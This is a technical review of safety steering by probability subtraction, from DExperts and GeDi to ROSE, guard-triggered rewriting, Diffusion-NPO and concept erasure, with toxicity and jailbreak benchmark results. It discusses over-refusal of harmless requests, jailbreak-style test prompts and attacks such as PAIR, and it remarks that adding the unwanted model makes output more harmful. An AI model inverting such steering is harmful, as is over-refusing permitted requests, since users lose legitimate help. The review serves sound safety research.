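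Their main addition is a union operator, which takes the larger of two models' probabilities for each token. They subtract a·union(M_toxic, M) in place of a·M_toxic. If M already gives a token the higher probability, the union is just M, and the token keeps its original weight. If M_toxic gives the higher probability, the subtraction applies in full. Both cases fit in one expression:

M(x) · [the smaller of 1 and M(x)/M_toxic(x)]^λ

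The factor lies between 0 and 1, so the limit on off-support samples also applies to the next token. Only the rescaling can raise a token's probability, and it multiplies every token's probability by the same amount. In the three-token example at a = 0.96 (λ = 24), the harmful token's probability falls below one in a million, while the junk token's only doubles, to 0.002%.

Dekoninck and colleagues had three models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from /pol/, a forum on 4chan. Each cell in the table gives the average Perspective API toxicity score, then the perplexity under the base model.

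| Formula | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.288, 13.5 | 0.264, 22.9 | 0.269, 19.8 |
| Plain subtraction, a = 0.6 | 0.208, 12.7 | 0.183, 32.4 | 0.190, 23.1 |
| Union, a = 0.96 | 0.201, 11.1 | 0.170, 22.9 | 0.193, 19.7 |
| Union, a = 0.99 | 0.186, 12.1 | 0.171, 26.2 | 0.188, 24.2 |

At a = 0.96, the union operator reduces toxicity about as much as plain subtraction without ever raising perplexity above the base model's. GPT-4, judging the replies on toxicity and relevance, chose the union version in 40% of the Llama pairs and plain subtraction in 38%. The gaps were wider for the other two models.

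Perplexity rises at a = 0.99, where λ is 99. A token that is just 10% more likely under the toxic model than under the base model keeps a tenth of its weight at λ = 24, but less than a ten-thousandth at λ = 99. In a hostile conversation, that could remove most of the likely words and make unlikely ones more probable after rescaling.

### Choosing tokens and choosing texts

All these methods rescale the weights after every token. Sampling whole texts from the quotient would require rescaling only once, over all possible texts, and would give a different distribution.

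In an invented example, a model replies to an angry message in two steps. It opens with "Thanks" or "Well", then continues politely or with an insult. The base model uses each opening half the time. The toxic model opens with "Thanks" only 20% of the time, which makes "Thanks" look like the safer start, even though both models follow it with a sarcastic insult to the reader 90% of the time. After "Well", the base model insults the reader half the time and the toxic model 90% of the time.

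At λ = 1, the weight of each opening is its squared base probability divided by its toxic probability, which gives 0.25/0.2 = 1.25 for "Thanks" and 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125 for "Well". After rescaling, the sampler opens with "Thanks" 80% of the time. At the second step the two models assign the same probabilities, so subtraction changes nothing and 90% of the replies that open with "Thanks" are insults.

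| Reply | Base model | Token by token | Whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks", insult | 45% | 72% | 53% |
| "Thanks", polite | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| "Well", insult | 25% | 2% | 4% |
| "Well", polite | 25% | 18% | 37% |
| All insults | 70% | 74% | 57% |

Subtracting token by token makes insults more common than they were without subtraction. Applying the same formula to whole texts makes them less common.

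To see where the gap comes from, let Z_t be the total of the weights at step t, before rescaling. The token-by-token sampler divides by Z_t at every step, so it produces a text x with probability

[p(x)^(1+λ) / q(x)^λ] / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)

The whole-text target has the same numerator but divides it by one constant. The product of the Z_t varies from text to text because each total depends on the words so far. In the example, Z_2 is 1 after "Thanks" and about 2.8 after "Well". A large total means that the base model still has good continuations to which the toxic model gives low probability, and rescaling at each step discards this information.

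Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the same gap for multiplication in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", multiplied the predictions, and generated 200 completions. Multiplying token by token gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", compared with multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. They then scored the completions under a prompt asking for a favourite physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-completion probabilities and 0.090 with the token-by-token ones.

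The whole-text quotient can fail to define a distribution because there are infinitely many texts, and their total weight can be infinite even when every next-token distribution is well defined. Suppose the base model writes "ha" or stops, each with probability 0.5, and the dispreferred model writes "ha" with probability 0.2. At λ = 1, each extra "ha" multiplies a text's weight by 0.5²/0.2 = 1.25. Longer texts always weigh more, so the total is infinite and no distribution matches the formula. The token-by-token sampler still works, and writes four "ha"s on average. With a length limit, the whole-text target exists but favours the longest texts. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that an upper limit on the multiplier is enough to rule out an infinite total. The complement target's multiplier has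 such a limit, but the quotient's does not.

The complement target at λ = 1 also closes the gap between tokens and texts. Let h be the probability that the finished text will be unwanted, given the words so far. Choosing each token with probability

p(token) · (1 − h after the token) / (1 − h before it)

gives exactly the distribution of acceptable texts. In the example, h is 0.9 after "Thanks" and 0.5 after "Well", so the sampler opens with "Well" five times out of six and then never insults anyone. If the dispreferred model really describes the base model's unwanted texts, h is π·q/p, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the words so far. Language models supply both numbers, so the software has to estimate only π.

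When no such model exists, estimating h requires looking ahead to possible completions of the text. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) does this using the gradient of a verifier, a network that scores complete texts for a property such as toxicity. It then reweights each probable next token by its estimated chance of leading to an acceptable text.

### Sequential Monte Carlo for text

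Instead of looking ahead, a sampler can write several texts at once and correct their proportions along the way. Loula and colleagues do this with sequential Monte Carlo, as the Feynman-Kac correctors do for images, using partial texts as the particles. The sampler adds a token to each text by the ordinary token-by-token rule, multiplies the text's weight by the total that the rescaling divided out, and then resamples.

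In the example with the angry message, 80% of the partial texts begin with "Thanks" and get a weight of 1, while 20% begin with "Well" and get a weight of about 2.8. Resampling changes the split to 59% and 41%, which are the proportions for whole texts. Choosing the tokens already produces the totals, so the correction adds almost no computation. Most of the extra computation comes from generating several texts.

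Loula and colleagues tested this on code, database queries, planning goals and molecules, using ten texts at a time. For database queries, a small Llama model was right 53.1% of the time. Enforcing the query language's grammar token by token raised this to 55.9%, and correcting the weights raised it to 59.7%. Adding resampling and a check on column names raised it to 62.0%. The weight correction made less difference on the other tasks. Loula and colleagues suggest that token-by-token errors are milder for code than for ordinary prose.

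Chan and colleagues combined the probabilities from pairs of prompts or models by multiplying them, averaging them, or taking the smaller or larger one. For products and minimums, accuracy was usually higher when the whole-text target was approximated more closely, but this did not hold for averages and maximums. Neither group tested subtraction or measured harm.

This method is likely to work less well for subtraction. At any positive λ, the total Z_t is at least 1 and grows as the two models' predictions differ more, so a few texts can soon hold most of the weight. According to both papers, without resampling, the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the target and the sampler's proposals. Resampling helps by dropping poor texts early, but it can only copy openings that the sampler has already written. If all ten texts open with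 "Thanks", which happens about one time in nine in the example, reweighting cannot produce a text that opens with "Well".

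## Toxicity and safety tests on language models

Researchers first used these formulas to reduce toxic wording, such as an insult that a model adds after a harmless prompt. Since 2024, most tests have measured whether a chatbot will help someone do harm. The older experiments are still the most direct evidence on subtraction itself, because one of them compares subtraction with and without a model of acceptable text.

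### Three early systems

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a small language model that imitates toxic or non-toxic text, depending on a label. Bayes' rule turns its two predictions into the probability that the text so far, extended by a candidate token, is non-toxic. The sampler gives each token the weight

p(token) · p(non-toxic | text so far and token)^λ

The second factor is 1 − p(c|x), so this method applies the complement target one token at a time. The recommended λ is 30, which is so strong that a token keeps only 4% of its weight if the small model gives it a 10% probability of being toxic.

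Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, did without a second model. They ran the base model once normally and once after a sentence announcing that the text contains, for example, hate speech. Tokens that the announcement doesn't make more likely keep their full weight. The others get

p(token) · exp(−λ · [p(token | announcement) − p(token)])

Here λ multiplies a difference of probabilities, while the other methods use log-probabilities. At λ = 10, a token keeps 5% of its weight if the announcement raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.5. A slur whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 keeps 91%, even though it became ten times as likely.

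The full version of *DExperts* adds an expert, tuned on non-toxic comments from the same source as the anti-expert's toxic ones. With p⁺ for the expert and p⁻ for the anti-expert, the weight is

p(token) · [p⁺(token) / p⁻(token)]^λ

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the odds that the text is non-toxic. *DExperts* therefore multiplies the base probability by a power of the odds, which have no upper limit, while *GeDi* multiplies it by a power of a probability, which can't exceed 1. The limit on off-support samples applies to *GeDi* and self-debiasing but not to *DExperts*. Before it subtracts, *DExperts* instead keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the base model's probability.

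### What the expert cancels

An anti-expert tuned on toxic online comments learns their informal style and lack of news vocabulary as well as their toxicity. Subtracting it alone therefore steers the output away from the style of comments as well as from toxicity. The expert, tuned on non-toxic comments, has learned the same style, so the shared features cancel in the ratio p⁺/p⁻, leaving mainly the difference between toxic and non-toxic comments.

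In an invented example, the base model gives three words the same probability, and λ is 2:

| Word | Base | Anti-expert | Expert | Chance, anti-expert only | Chance, with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spokesman" | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 98.9% | 49.8% |
| "guy" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.0% | 49.8% |
| "idiot" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Both versions nearly eliminate "idiot". But the version without the expert makes "spokesman" a hundred times as likely as "guy", although neither word is toxic. If this happened at every step, the text would be odd and monotonous.

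### The test on RealToxicityPrompts

RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020, is a collection of sentence openings from the web. Liu and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 non-toxic openings from it and used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, to generate 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. They tuned their anti-experts on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and their experts on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic.

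In the table, the toxic share is the percentage of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API. Perplexity is calculated with the larger GPT-2 XL. Diversity is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

| Method | Average highest toxicity | Toxic share | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
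| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 trained further on clean text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| *GeDi* | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| *DExperts*, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| *DExperts*, small expert and anti-expert | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| *DExperts*, large expert and anti-expert | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The anti-expert-only version tests subtraction most directly. It removed a good deal of toxicity, but it doubled the perplexity and was the only method to reduce diversity substantially. Adding the large expert at the same λ of 2 improved all four measures, so the gain in fluency didn't come from less effective subtraction. Both versions had already discarded the least likely tokens, so junk tokens can't explain the anti-expert-only version's losses in fluency and diversity. Liu and colleagues attribute these losses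 to a less effective contrast between the base model and the anti-expert, which fits the invented example.

*GeDi* has the highest perplexity even though its multiplier is bounded, possibly because its λ is 30. At that value, if a tenth of the probability at some step is toxic, the bound still allows an unlikely token to become about 24 times as likely. The *GeDi* runs also penalised repeated words, which tends to raise perplexity.

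The expert matters even more when the goal is to replace one quality with another. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive sentiment, using openings that it always continued negatively. The full method made 36% of the continuations positive, while subtracting only a model of negative reviews made 4% positive. The comparison isn't quite fair because the full method used a λ of 3.2 and the other a λ of 2, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

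Human raters also compared the toxicity of single continuations from *DExperts* and other methods, using 120 openings and three raters per comparison. They rated *DExperts* as fluent as GPT-2, and less toxic 10% more often than more toxic. This difference is smaller than the fall in the toxic share from 52% to 13%, but that share depends on the worst of 25 continuations, and a single continuation of a harmless opening is usually harmless even without steering.

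The method needs fairly little computing time and training data. GPT-2 alone took 0.09 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.19 with the small pair and 0.33 with the large one. Three minutes of tuning on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match *GeDi*'s toxicity. Because the method needs only the base model's output, Liu and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's public interface, which returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The toxic share fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

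### Harder prompts and other models

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) retested several methods on 1,199 "challenging" openings from the same collection. It again used GPT-2 Large, but drew only three continuations per opening, at a temperature of 0.1, where the model almost always chooses its most likely token. The share of openings with a toxic continuation was 63.9% for GPT-2, 56.2% for *DExperts* and 25.0% for *GeDi*, which reverses the earlier ranking of the two methods.

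The low temperature may explain why *DExperts* had so little effect. If one token is twice as likely as another at normal temperature, it is about a thousand times as likely at 0.1. If the software applies the temperature before it selects the candidates, often only one token will remain, and subtraction can't change anything. The perplexities are consistent with this, at 4.13 for GPT-2 and 4.18 for *DExperts*, compared with 7.46 for *GeDi*. Saglam and Kalogerias also note that Perspective API changes over time, so they rescored every method. Because of these changes, toxicity scores from papers published in different years aren't directly comparable.

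*Detoxification for LLM* tests *DExperts* as a baseline on four models. The prompts are statements about social groups, some openly hateful and others only implicitly so. The toxic share is again based on 25 continuations per prompt, but a classifier called Detoxify scores them.

| Base model | Toxic share, base → *DExperts* | Perplexity, base → *DExperts* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% → 48% | 17.5 → 18.1 |
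| LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 45% | 7.5 → 10.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 60% | 16.7 → 26.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 29% | 10.7 → 28.2 |

The more toxicity *DExperts* removed, the more it raised perplexity. It did not come close on any of these models to the original result, in which the toxic share fell by three quarters while perplexity rose by about a quarter. Hateful prompts are harder than innocent ones because an ordinary continuation of a hateful statement is likely to be hateful too.

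The paper's decoding method, soft contrastive decoding, subtracts only from tokens that the toxic model prefers, and subtracts more when the two models disagree more. The group used it to rewrite toxic training text. When GPT2-XL was trained on text that a 3-billion-parameter model had rewritten using only a prompt, the toxic share was 48%. Adding subtraction to the rewriting lowered it to 26%, at almost the same perplexity. With a 7-billion-parameter rewriting model, subtraction made almost no difference. The formula is also hard to justify in terms of probability, because it subtracts the absolute value of the toxic model's logits. Adding a constant to all the logits changes the amount subtracted but not the toxic model's probabilities.

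### Text by and about minorities

A model can score well on toxicity tests partly by avoiding certain dialects and mentions of certain people. Two studies from 2021 looked for this: *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Xu, Pathak and colleagues, and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues. Both found that detoxified models became worse at predicting text about minority groups and text in the dialects those groups use, such as African American English. Xu and colleagues included *GeDi* in their tests, but neither study tested *DExperts*.

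The likely cause is in the training labels. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity or comes from a racial minority. A dispreferred model can learn the same association. Suppose a group's name is twice as common in the toxic comments as in the non-toxic ones because people insult that group. At λ = 2, *DExperts* would cut the name's weight to a quarter in every context, including a sentence about a school or a wedding. The expert cancels only what the two sets of comments have in common, so it can't correct this error.

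Welbl and colleagues also found that after a strong intervention, people often disagreed with the remaining high automatic scores. Many of the outputs a classifier still flags are therefore false alarms, and increasing the subtraction to remove them would do more harm than good. Whether language is toxic also depends on who is speaking. Liu and colleagues give the example of slurs that a group has reclaimed, and hope for systems that users can adapt to their own experience of language.

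### Harmful wording and harmful help

An insult usually shows in one or two words, and a model of toxic text assigns those words a much higher probability than the base model does. Instructions for something dangerous may contain no suspicious words. Each step can read like a recipe or a repair manual, so a model of harmful text and an ordinary model may assign nearly the same probabilities to the next word.

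The two models differ most at the start of the reply, where a chatbot either refuses or begins to help. Suppose the dispreferred model is the same chatbot with an unsafe prompt that tells it never to refuse. The next table uses invented numbers, plain subtraction at λ = 1, and only two openings, refusing and helping.

| Request | Refusal, base model | Refusal, unsafe prompt | Refusal after subtraction |
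|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30% | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless | 2% | 0.01% | 81% |

Subtracting the unsafe-prompted model makes refusals of harmful requests more likely, as intended (first row). It also makes refusals of harmless requests more likely (second row), because the unsafe prompt makes those refusals rarer too. A plausibility cutoff would prevent the unnecessary refusals, but it would also block refusals of harmful requests if an attacker had made those refusals unlikely enough. If the reply has already begun to help with a harmful request, both models may predict similar continuations, in which case subtraction would do little to stop it.

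A low rate of harmful replies is weak evidence of successful steering unless the same test counts refusals of harmless requests. Anyone who controls a model's decoding can also add the model of the unwanted behaviour instead of subtracting it, to make the output more harmful.

### Subtracting an unsafe prompt

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of subtraction in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*. They gave the model a safe system prompt (instructions placed before the user's request) and subtracted α times the same model's logits under a reversed, unsafe prompt. For written answers, they set α to 0.5 and always took the highest-scoring token. Hu and colleagues used the same formula in *CARE*, where it flattened the distribution and ruined the text. Flattening matters much less when the software always takes the top token, because it doesn't change which token that is. At α = 0.5, the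 formula selects the same token as plain subtraction at λ = 1.

The main tests used Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions but given no special safety training. ChatGPT judged the replies, and the table gives the safety score, which is the percentage that passed.

| Model and method | DangerousQA | HarmfulQA | XSTest, unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, safe prompt | 69.0 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
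| Alpaca-7B, unsafe prompt | 24.0 | 36.8 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca-7B, subtraction | 76.5 | 75.5 | 88.0 |
| Alpaca-13B, safe prompt | 71.5 | 60.3 | 74.5 |
| Alpaca-13B, unsafe prompt | 18.0 | 26.4 | 47.0 |
| Alpaca-13B, subtraction | 85.0 | 74.3 | 85.5 |

On DangerousQA, subtraction reduced harmful replies from 31% to 23.5% for the smaller model, Alpaca-7B, and from 28.5% to 15% for the larger one. The safe system prompt had a much larger effect on Alpaca-7B, reducing harmful replies from 75% to 31% before subtraction was applied.

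Some of the gain may have little to do with harm. On CValues, a Chinese multiple-choice test of responsible behaviour, subtracting the prediction made with an unsafe prompt raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. Replacing the unsafe prompt with nonsense about a "pineapple-scented juggler" still gave 71.7%, and using no prompt gave 71.4%. Subtracting the prediction made without a prompt is essentially classifier-free guidance towards the safe prompt, so most of the improvement could come from the model following its instructions more closely. The unsafe prompt had a clearer advantage on SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test, where it raised accuracy in English from 60.2% to 60.7%, while using no prompt lowered it to 55.1%.

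Among models that already had safety training, LLaMA2-chat-7B improved from 75.8% to 79.6% on CValues, while Qwen-chat-7B barely changed, going from 89.19% to 89.25%. Alpaca-7B's performance on the same test declined when Zhong and colleagues raised α to 1.1.

XSTest includes 250 safe requests that resemble harmful ones, designed to catch unnecessary refusals, but Zhong and colleagues report results only for its 200 unsafe requests. The best evidence on helpfulness comes from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, on which Alpaca-7B's win rate rose from 37.3% to 43.2%. Frequent refusals of everyday requests would probably have lowered that rate. The result doesn't show how the method handles requests that only sound dangerous, which the arithmetic above suggests are the most likely to be refused unnecessarily. The method processes every query twice, which roughly doubles the computation.

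### Subtracting a model's own layers

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, avoided a second prompt by looking inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the software can turn the state after any layer into a prediction of the next token. Dong and colleagues choose three of these layers:

- The "toxic" layer is the one whose internal state differs most between a safe and an unsafe reply.
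- The "safety" layer is the one whose token predictions differ most from the toxic layer's.
- The "hallucination" layer is the one whose predictions differ most from the final output.

The method adds the predictions of the toxic and hallucination layers, subtracts those of the safety layer, and uses the result as the model of unwanted behaviour. Each token's score is its final log-probability minus its log-probability under this combination, with a plausibility cutoff of 0.1. A faster mode uses a fixed toxic layer for each model.

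The procedure doesn't fully justify the names, since a layer that differs greatly from the toxic layer isn't necessarily safe. The printed combination of probabilities can also be negative, in which case its logarithm is undefined.

The results depend heavily on which model judges the replies. Dong and colleagues used a RoBERTa classifier and GPT-4o, and warn that RoBERTa reacts to particular tokens rather than to a reply's meaning. The table gives the percentage of replies each judge rated safe, before and after subtraction. SafeEdit consists of harmful requests inside prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

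| Model and test | RoBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, SafeEdit | 42.1 → 57.9 | 36.7 → 41.6 |
| Llama 2 chat, SafeEdit | 57.5 → 65.9 | 42.9 → 45.7 |
| Llama 2 chat, DangerousQA | 94.1 → 98.0 | 39.6 → 34.7 |
| Llama 2 uncensored, DangerousQA | 40.6 → 62.4 | 86.1 → 82.2 |

On SafeEdit, the improvement measured by GPT-4o was about a third of that measured by RoBERTa. On DangerousQA, the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions. One would expect this if the method removes suspicious words more reliably than harmful content. However, GPT-4o's scores are also questionable, because it rated the uncensored Llama far safer than the version with safety training.

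Dong and colleagues also compared their method with SafeDecoding, which uses an additional model tuned for safety. On Llama 2 chat, an automated attack called PAIR succeeded 18% of the time with no defence, 10% with layer subtraction and 4% with SafeDecoding. On AlpacaEval's harmless instructions, the "success" rates were 93.9%, 91.8% and 77.6% respectively. Success here presumably means that the model answered. If so, SafeDecoding refused more than a fifth of harmless requests, while layer subtraction refused only slightly more than the undefended model.

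The method adds a small but uncertain amount of computation. The paper reports an increase of about 2%, but its timings show about 5% for Mistral and 16% for Qwen2. Llama 2 uncensored was 6% slower in one comparison and 14% faster in another.

### Subtracting only after an alarm

After seeing how constant subtraction affected the text, Hu and colleagues tried leaving most of it unchanged. Their system withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user while a second model, called a guard, checks the reply every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the reply, the system deletes those 40 tokens and generates them again, up to five times.

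The experiment used BeaverTails, a set of questions for testing safety, to compare several ways of rewriting the deleted passage. Quality is the win rate against GPT-4o's replies, as judged by GPT-4o. Waiting time is the average number of tokens the user has to wait for.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful replies | Quality | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction at every token, α = 1 | 6.55% | about 0 | – |
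| After an alarm, write again normally | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66 |
| After an alarm, subtract at α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.6 | 58 |
| After the first alarm, subtract until the end | 3.54% | 45.4 | 40 |
| After an alarm, insert self-criticism | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57 |

Applying subtraction only to flagged passages preserved most of the quality. It also produced fewer harmful replies than constant subtraction, because the guard can reject a bad second attempt. Regenerating flagged passages without subtraction left more than twice as many harmful replies, so subtraction contributed to the reduction.

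Self-criticism did equally well on safety and better on quality, without any subtraction. The system prompts the model to write a short reflection on its reply so far, beginning with an apology, and then continues from that text. Inserting only the opening words of the apology reduced harmful replies to 6.09%. For preventing harmful help, redirecting the reply seems to work at least as well as adjusting the probability of each word.

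The rates probably make every method that uses the guard look better than it is, because the same classifier decides which finished replies count as harmful, and any harmful replies it misses are not counted. The guard has 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the chatbot it supervises, so it adds considerable computation even when it flags nothing. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that fools the guard would prevent the intervention, and that the system lets the reply continue if all five attempts fail.

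## Building the subtraction in by training

All the methods so far subtract while the model is running. This often requires an extra prediction at every step, and anyone who controls the software can turn the subtraction off. Developers can instead use training to produce a better dispreferred model to subtract, train the base model to imitate the prediction that results from the subtraction, or subtract one model's weights (the numbers a network learns) from another's before generation begins.

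### A model trained to make disliked images

A negative prompt such as "blurry, low resolution" works only as well as the model has learned to link those words to the flaws they describe. In *Diffusion-NPO*, Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead train a second version of the image generator to make pictures people dislike. During sampling, this version's prediction replaces the generator's own prediction for the negative or empty prompt.

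The method needs no new data. Ordinary preference tuning uses pairs of images made from the same prompt, with a label showing which one people preferred. Wang and colleagues swap the labels and run the same training. If the training uses a reward model that scores each image from 0 to 1, they replace each score R with 1 − R.

Let θ be the base model's weights, η the change made by ordinary preference tuning, and δ the change made by the reversed version. The obvious choice is to use θ + η for the wanted prediction and θ + δ for the subtracted one, but Wang and colleagues found that these two predictions often differ too much, and subtraction magnifies any unrelated errors in them. They therefore include part of the ordinary tuning in the subtracted model:

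θ + αη + βδ, with α and β between 0 and 1

A penalty during the reversed training also keeps the weights close to the base model's. The subtraction has little effect if the two models are too similar, and produces blurred or unnatural images if they are too different.

An idealised version of preference tuning gives another reason to stay close to the base. Let r(x) be how much people like an image, and b the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. Ordinary tuning would ideally produce the density p(x)·exp(r(x)/b), up to a constant, and reversed tuning p(x)·exp(−r(x)/b). Subtracting the second model from the first at strength λ then gives

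p(x)·exp((1 + 2λ)·r(x)/b)

The exponent on the base density stays at one. If r is bounded, its multiplier is too, and a larger b narrows the multiplier's range. The multiplier for a model of nudity has no such bounds. Real tuning only approximates this ideal.

The reversed model improved results on every image generator tested. Adding it to a preference-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the higher-scoring image in 81% of comparisons under PickScore, a model that predicts which image people will prefer, and in 57% under ImageReward, a similar model. Ten times the usual amount of ordinary tuning raised the average PickScore only from 21.00 to 21.05, while combining one round of ordinary tuning with one of reversed tuning gave 21.47.

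Wang and colleagues also tried a form of autoguidance, subtracting the original SDXL's predictions from those of its preference-tuned version. The images were blurry, and PickScore fell to 21.44, below the original model's 22.06. They attribute this to the gap between the two models' predictions.

These scores measure how appealing the images are, and they are biased towards whatever the training rewarded. In a test on videos of animals, a reversed model trained with PickScore won 98% of comparisons on PickScore but only 50% and 54% on two other measures. Fifteen volunteers did prefer the method's images for their detail, colour and lighting. The same training could use pairs labelled for harmfulness, but none of these experiments measured harm. A follow-up, *Self-NPO* (2025), drops the preference labels and trains the negative model on the generator's own partly finished images.

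### Teaching a model to imitate the subtraction

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, remove the need for a second prompt. Their method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the retrained model in the safety tests on nudity. Its stated aim is the quotient target, p(x)/p(c|x)^λ. The training uses a frozen copy of the original model and repeats four steps:

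1. The model being trained produces a partly finished image from the unwanted prompt c, such as "nudity".
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with c and once with no prompt.
3. The software combines the two predictions as e(x) − λ(e(x|c) − e(x)), where e is the frozen copy's noise prediction.
4. The training adjusts the new model so that its own prediction for c moves closer to this combination.

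This takes 1,000 repetitions with one image each, and no training pictures. By comparison, retraining Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours.

A user of ordinary Stable Diffusion can leave the negative prompt blank or delete the safety filter from the code. ESD builds the subtraction into the weights, so there is no setting to turn off. This helps only if the user can't download the original model. Erased content can also reappear, and some attacks in Choi and colleagues' tests still succeeded against ESD.

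The training rule covers only one prompt, c, so the effect on other prompts, such as "a woman on a beach", depends on which weights the training changes. Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. It removes a concept mainly when the prompt names it, so it suits removing artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it, so it suits removing nudity.

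Ordinary guidance makes the subtraction stronger than λ suggests, because it multiplies the trained difference by the guidance scale g. If training has left the unprompted prediction unchanged, a user who types the erased concept gets

s(x) − gλ(s(x|c) − s(x))

At a guidance scale of 7.5, training with λ = 1 therefore acts like plain subtraction at a strength of 7.5, which can easily ruin a picture. A ruined picture may be acceptable when someone asks directly for banned content, but the same subtraction can also affect prompts that the network treats as similar.

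On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417. Gandikota and colleagues also trained versions at higher strengths and measured how well a classifier could recognise ten kinds of ordinary object in their images:

| Training strength λ | Nudity removed | Fall in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
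| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity but does almost five times as much damage to unrelated objects. FID on ordinary captions was 13.68 at λ = 1, slightly better than the original model's 14.50, and 17.27 at λ = 3.

Developers have since adapted this training to other kinds of generator. *Obliviate* (2026) applies it to models that produce images token by token and finds the same trade-off between erasure and FID, most sharply on EMU3-GEN. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for flow models such as Flux, with extra training terms that protect other concepts. Erasing a concept through training is especially useful for generators that normally make only one prediction per step.

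### Damage to related concepts

Gandikota and colleagues also erased ten objects, one at a time. On average, accuracy for the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, and accuracy for the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn lowered accuracy for the others to 49.4%. Accuracy for churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2% when they were erased, because the model sometimes removed the crosses and left the buildings.

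Most of those objects have little in common. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built EraseBench, a benchmark that tests closely related concepts. For example, they erase "cat", then ask for a "kitten", which should also be gone, and a "tiger", which should remain. CLIP checks whether each image matches its prompt. The table gives the CLIP accuracy before and after ESD.

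| Type of concept | Erased concept | Synonyms and paraphrases | Related concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86.5% → 24.5% | 90.2% → 50.5% | 85.0% → 65.9% |
| Artists' styles | 72.3% → 15.1% | 80.7% → 61.9% | 69.0% → 40.3% |

After the erasure, the model can still draw about half of the erased objects when the prompt uses another name for them, yet it loses over 40% of its accuracy on painters who resemble the erased one. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise finds that erasing a concept damages similar concepts more than dissimilar ones.

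Other erasure methods make different compromises. UCE, for example, kept accuracy on related objects at 82.7%, but accuracy on the objects it was meant to erase was still 41.8%. Even when the right object appears, it may have misaligned body parts or be poorly framed. Eleven people compared images of related concepts from the original model and from UCE, and they generally preferred the quality of the original model's images.

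Amara and colleagues tried to limit the damage by listing related concepts for the training to preserve. When they erased "cat" and protected animals such as tigers and panthers, images of the protected animals improved but were still distorted. The more animals they protected, the more the cat concept returned. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms worked better, and gave fewer artefacts in related images than erasing the concept alone.

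Subtraction during sampling can do similar damage, and sometimes more. Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to judge whether generated pictures looked like the work of particular artists. When the method was supposed to remove a different artist, participants found ESD-x's pictures more convincing than those made with Safe Latent Diffusion or a negative prompt. However, the study left both of those methods on for every request. A service could turn them off when they aren't needed, whereas ESD's changes affect every image.

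### Subtracting weights

Language models allow a more direct form of subtraction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, tune a model on toxic comments and call the resulting change in its weights a task vector. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

θ − λ(θ_toxic − θ) = (1 + λ)θ − λθ_toxic

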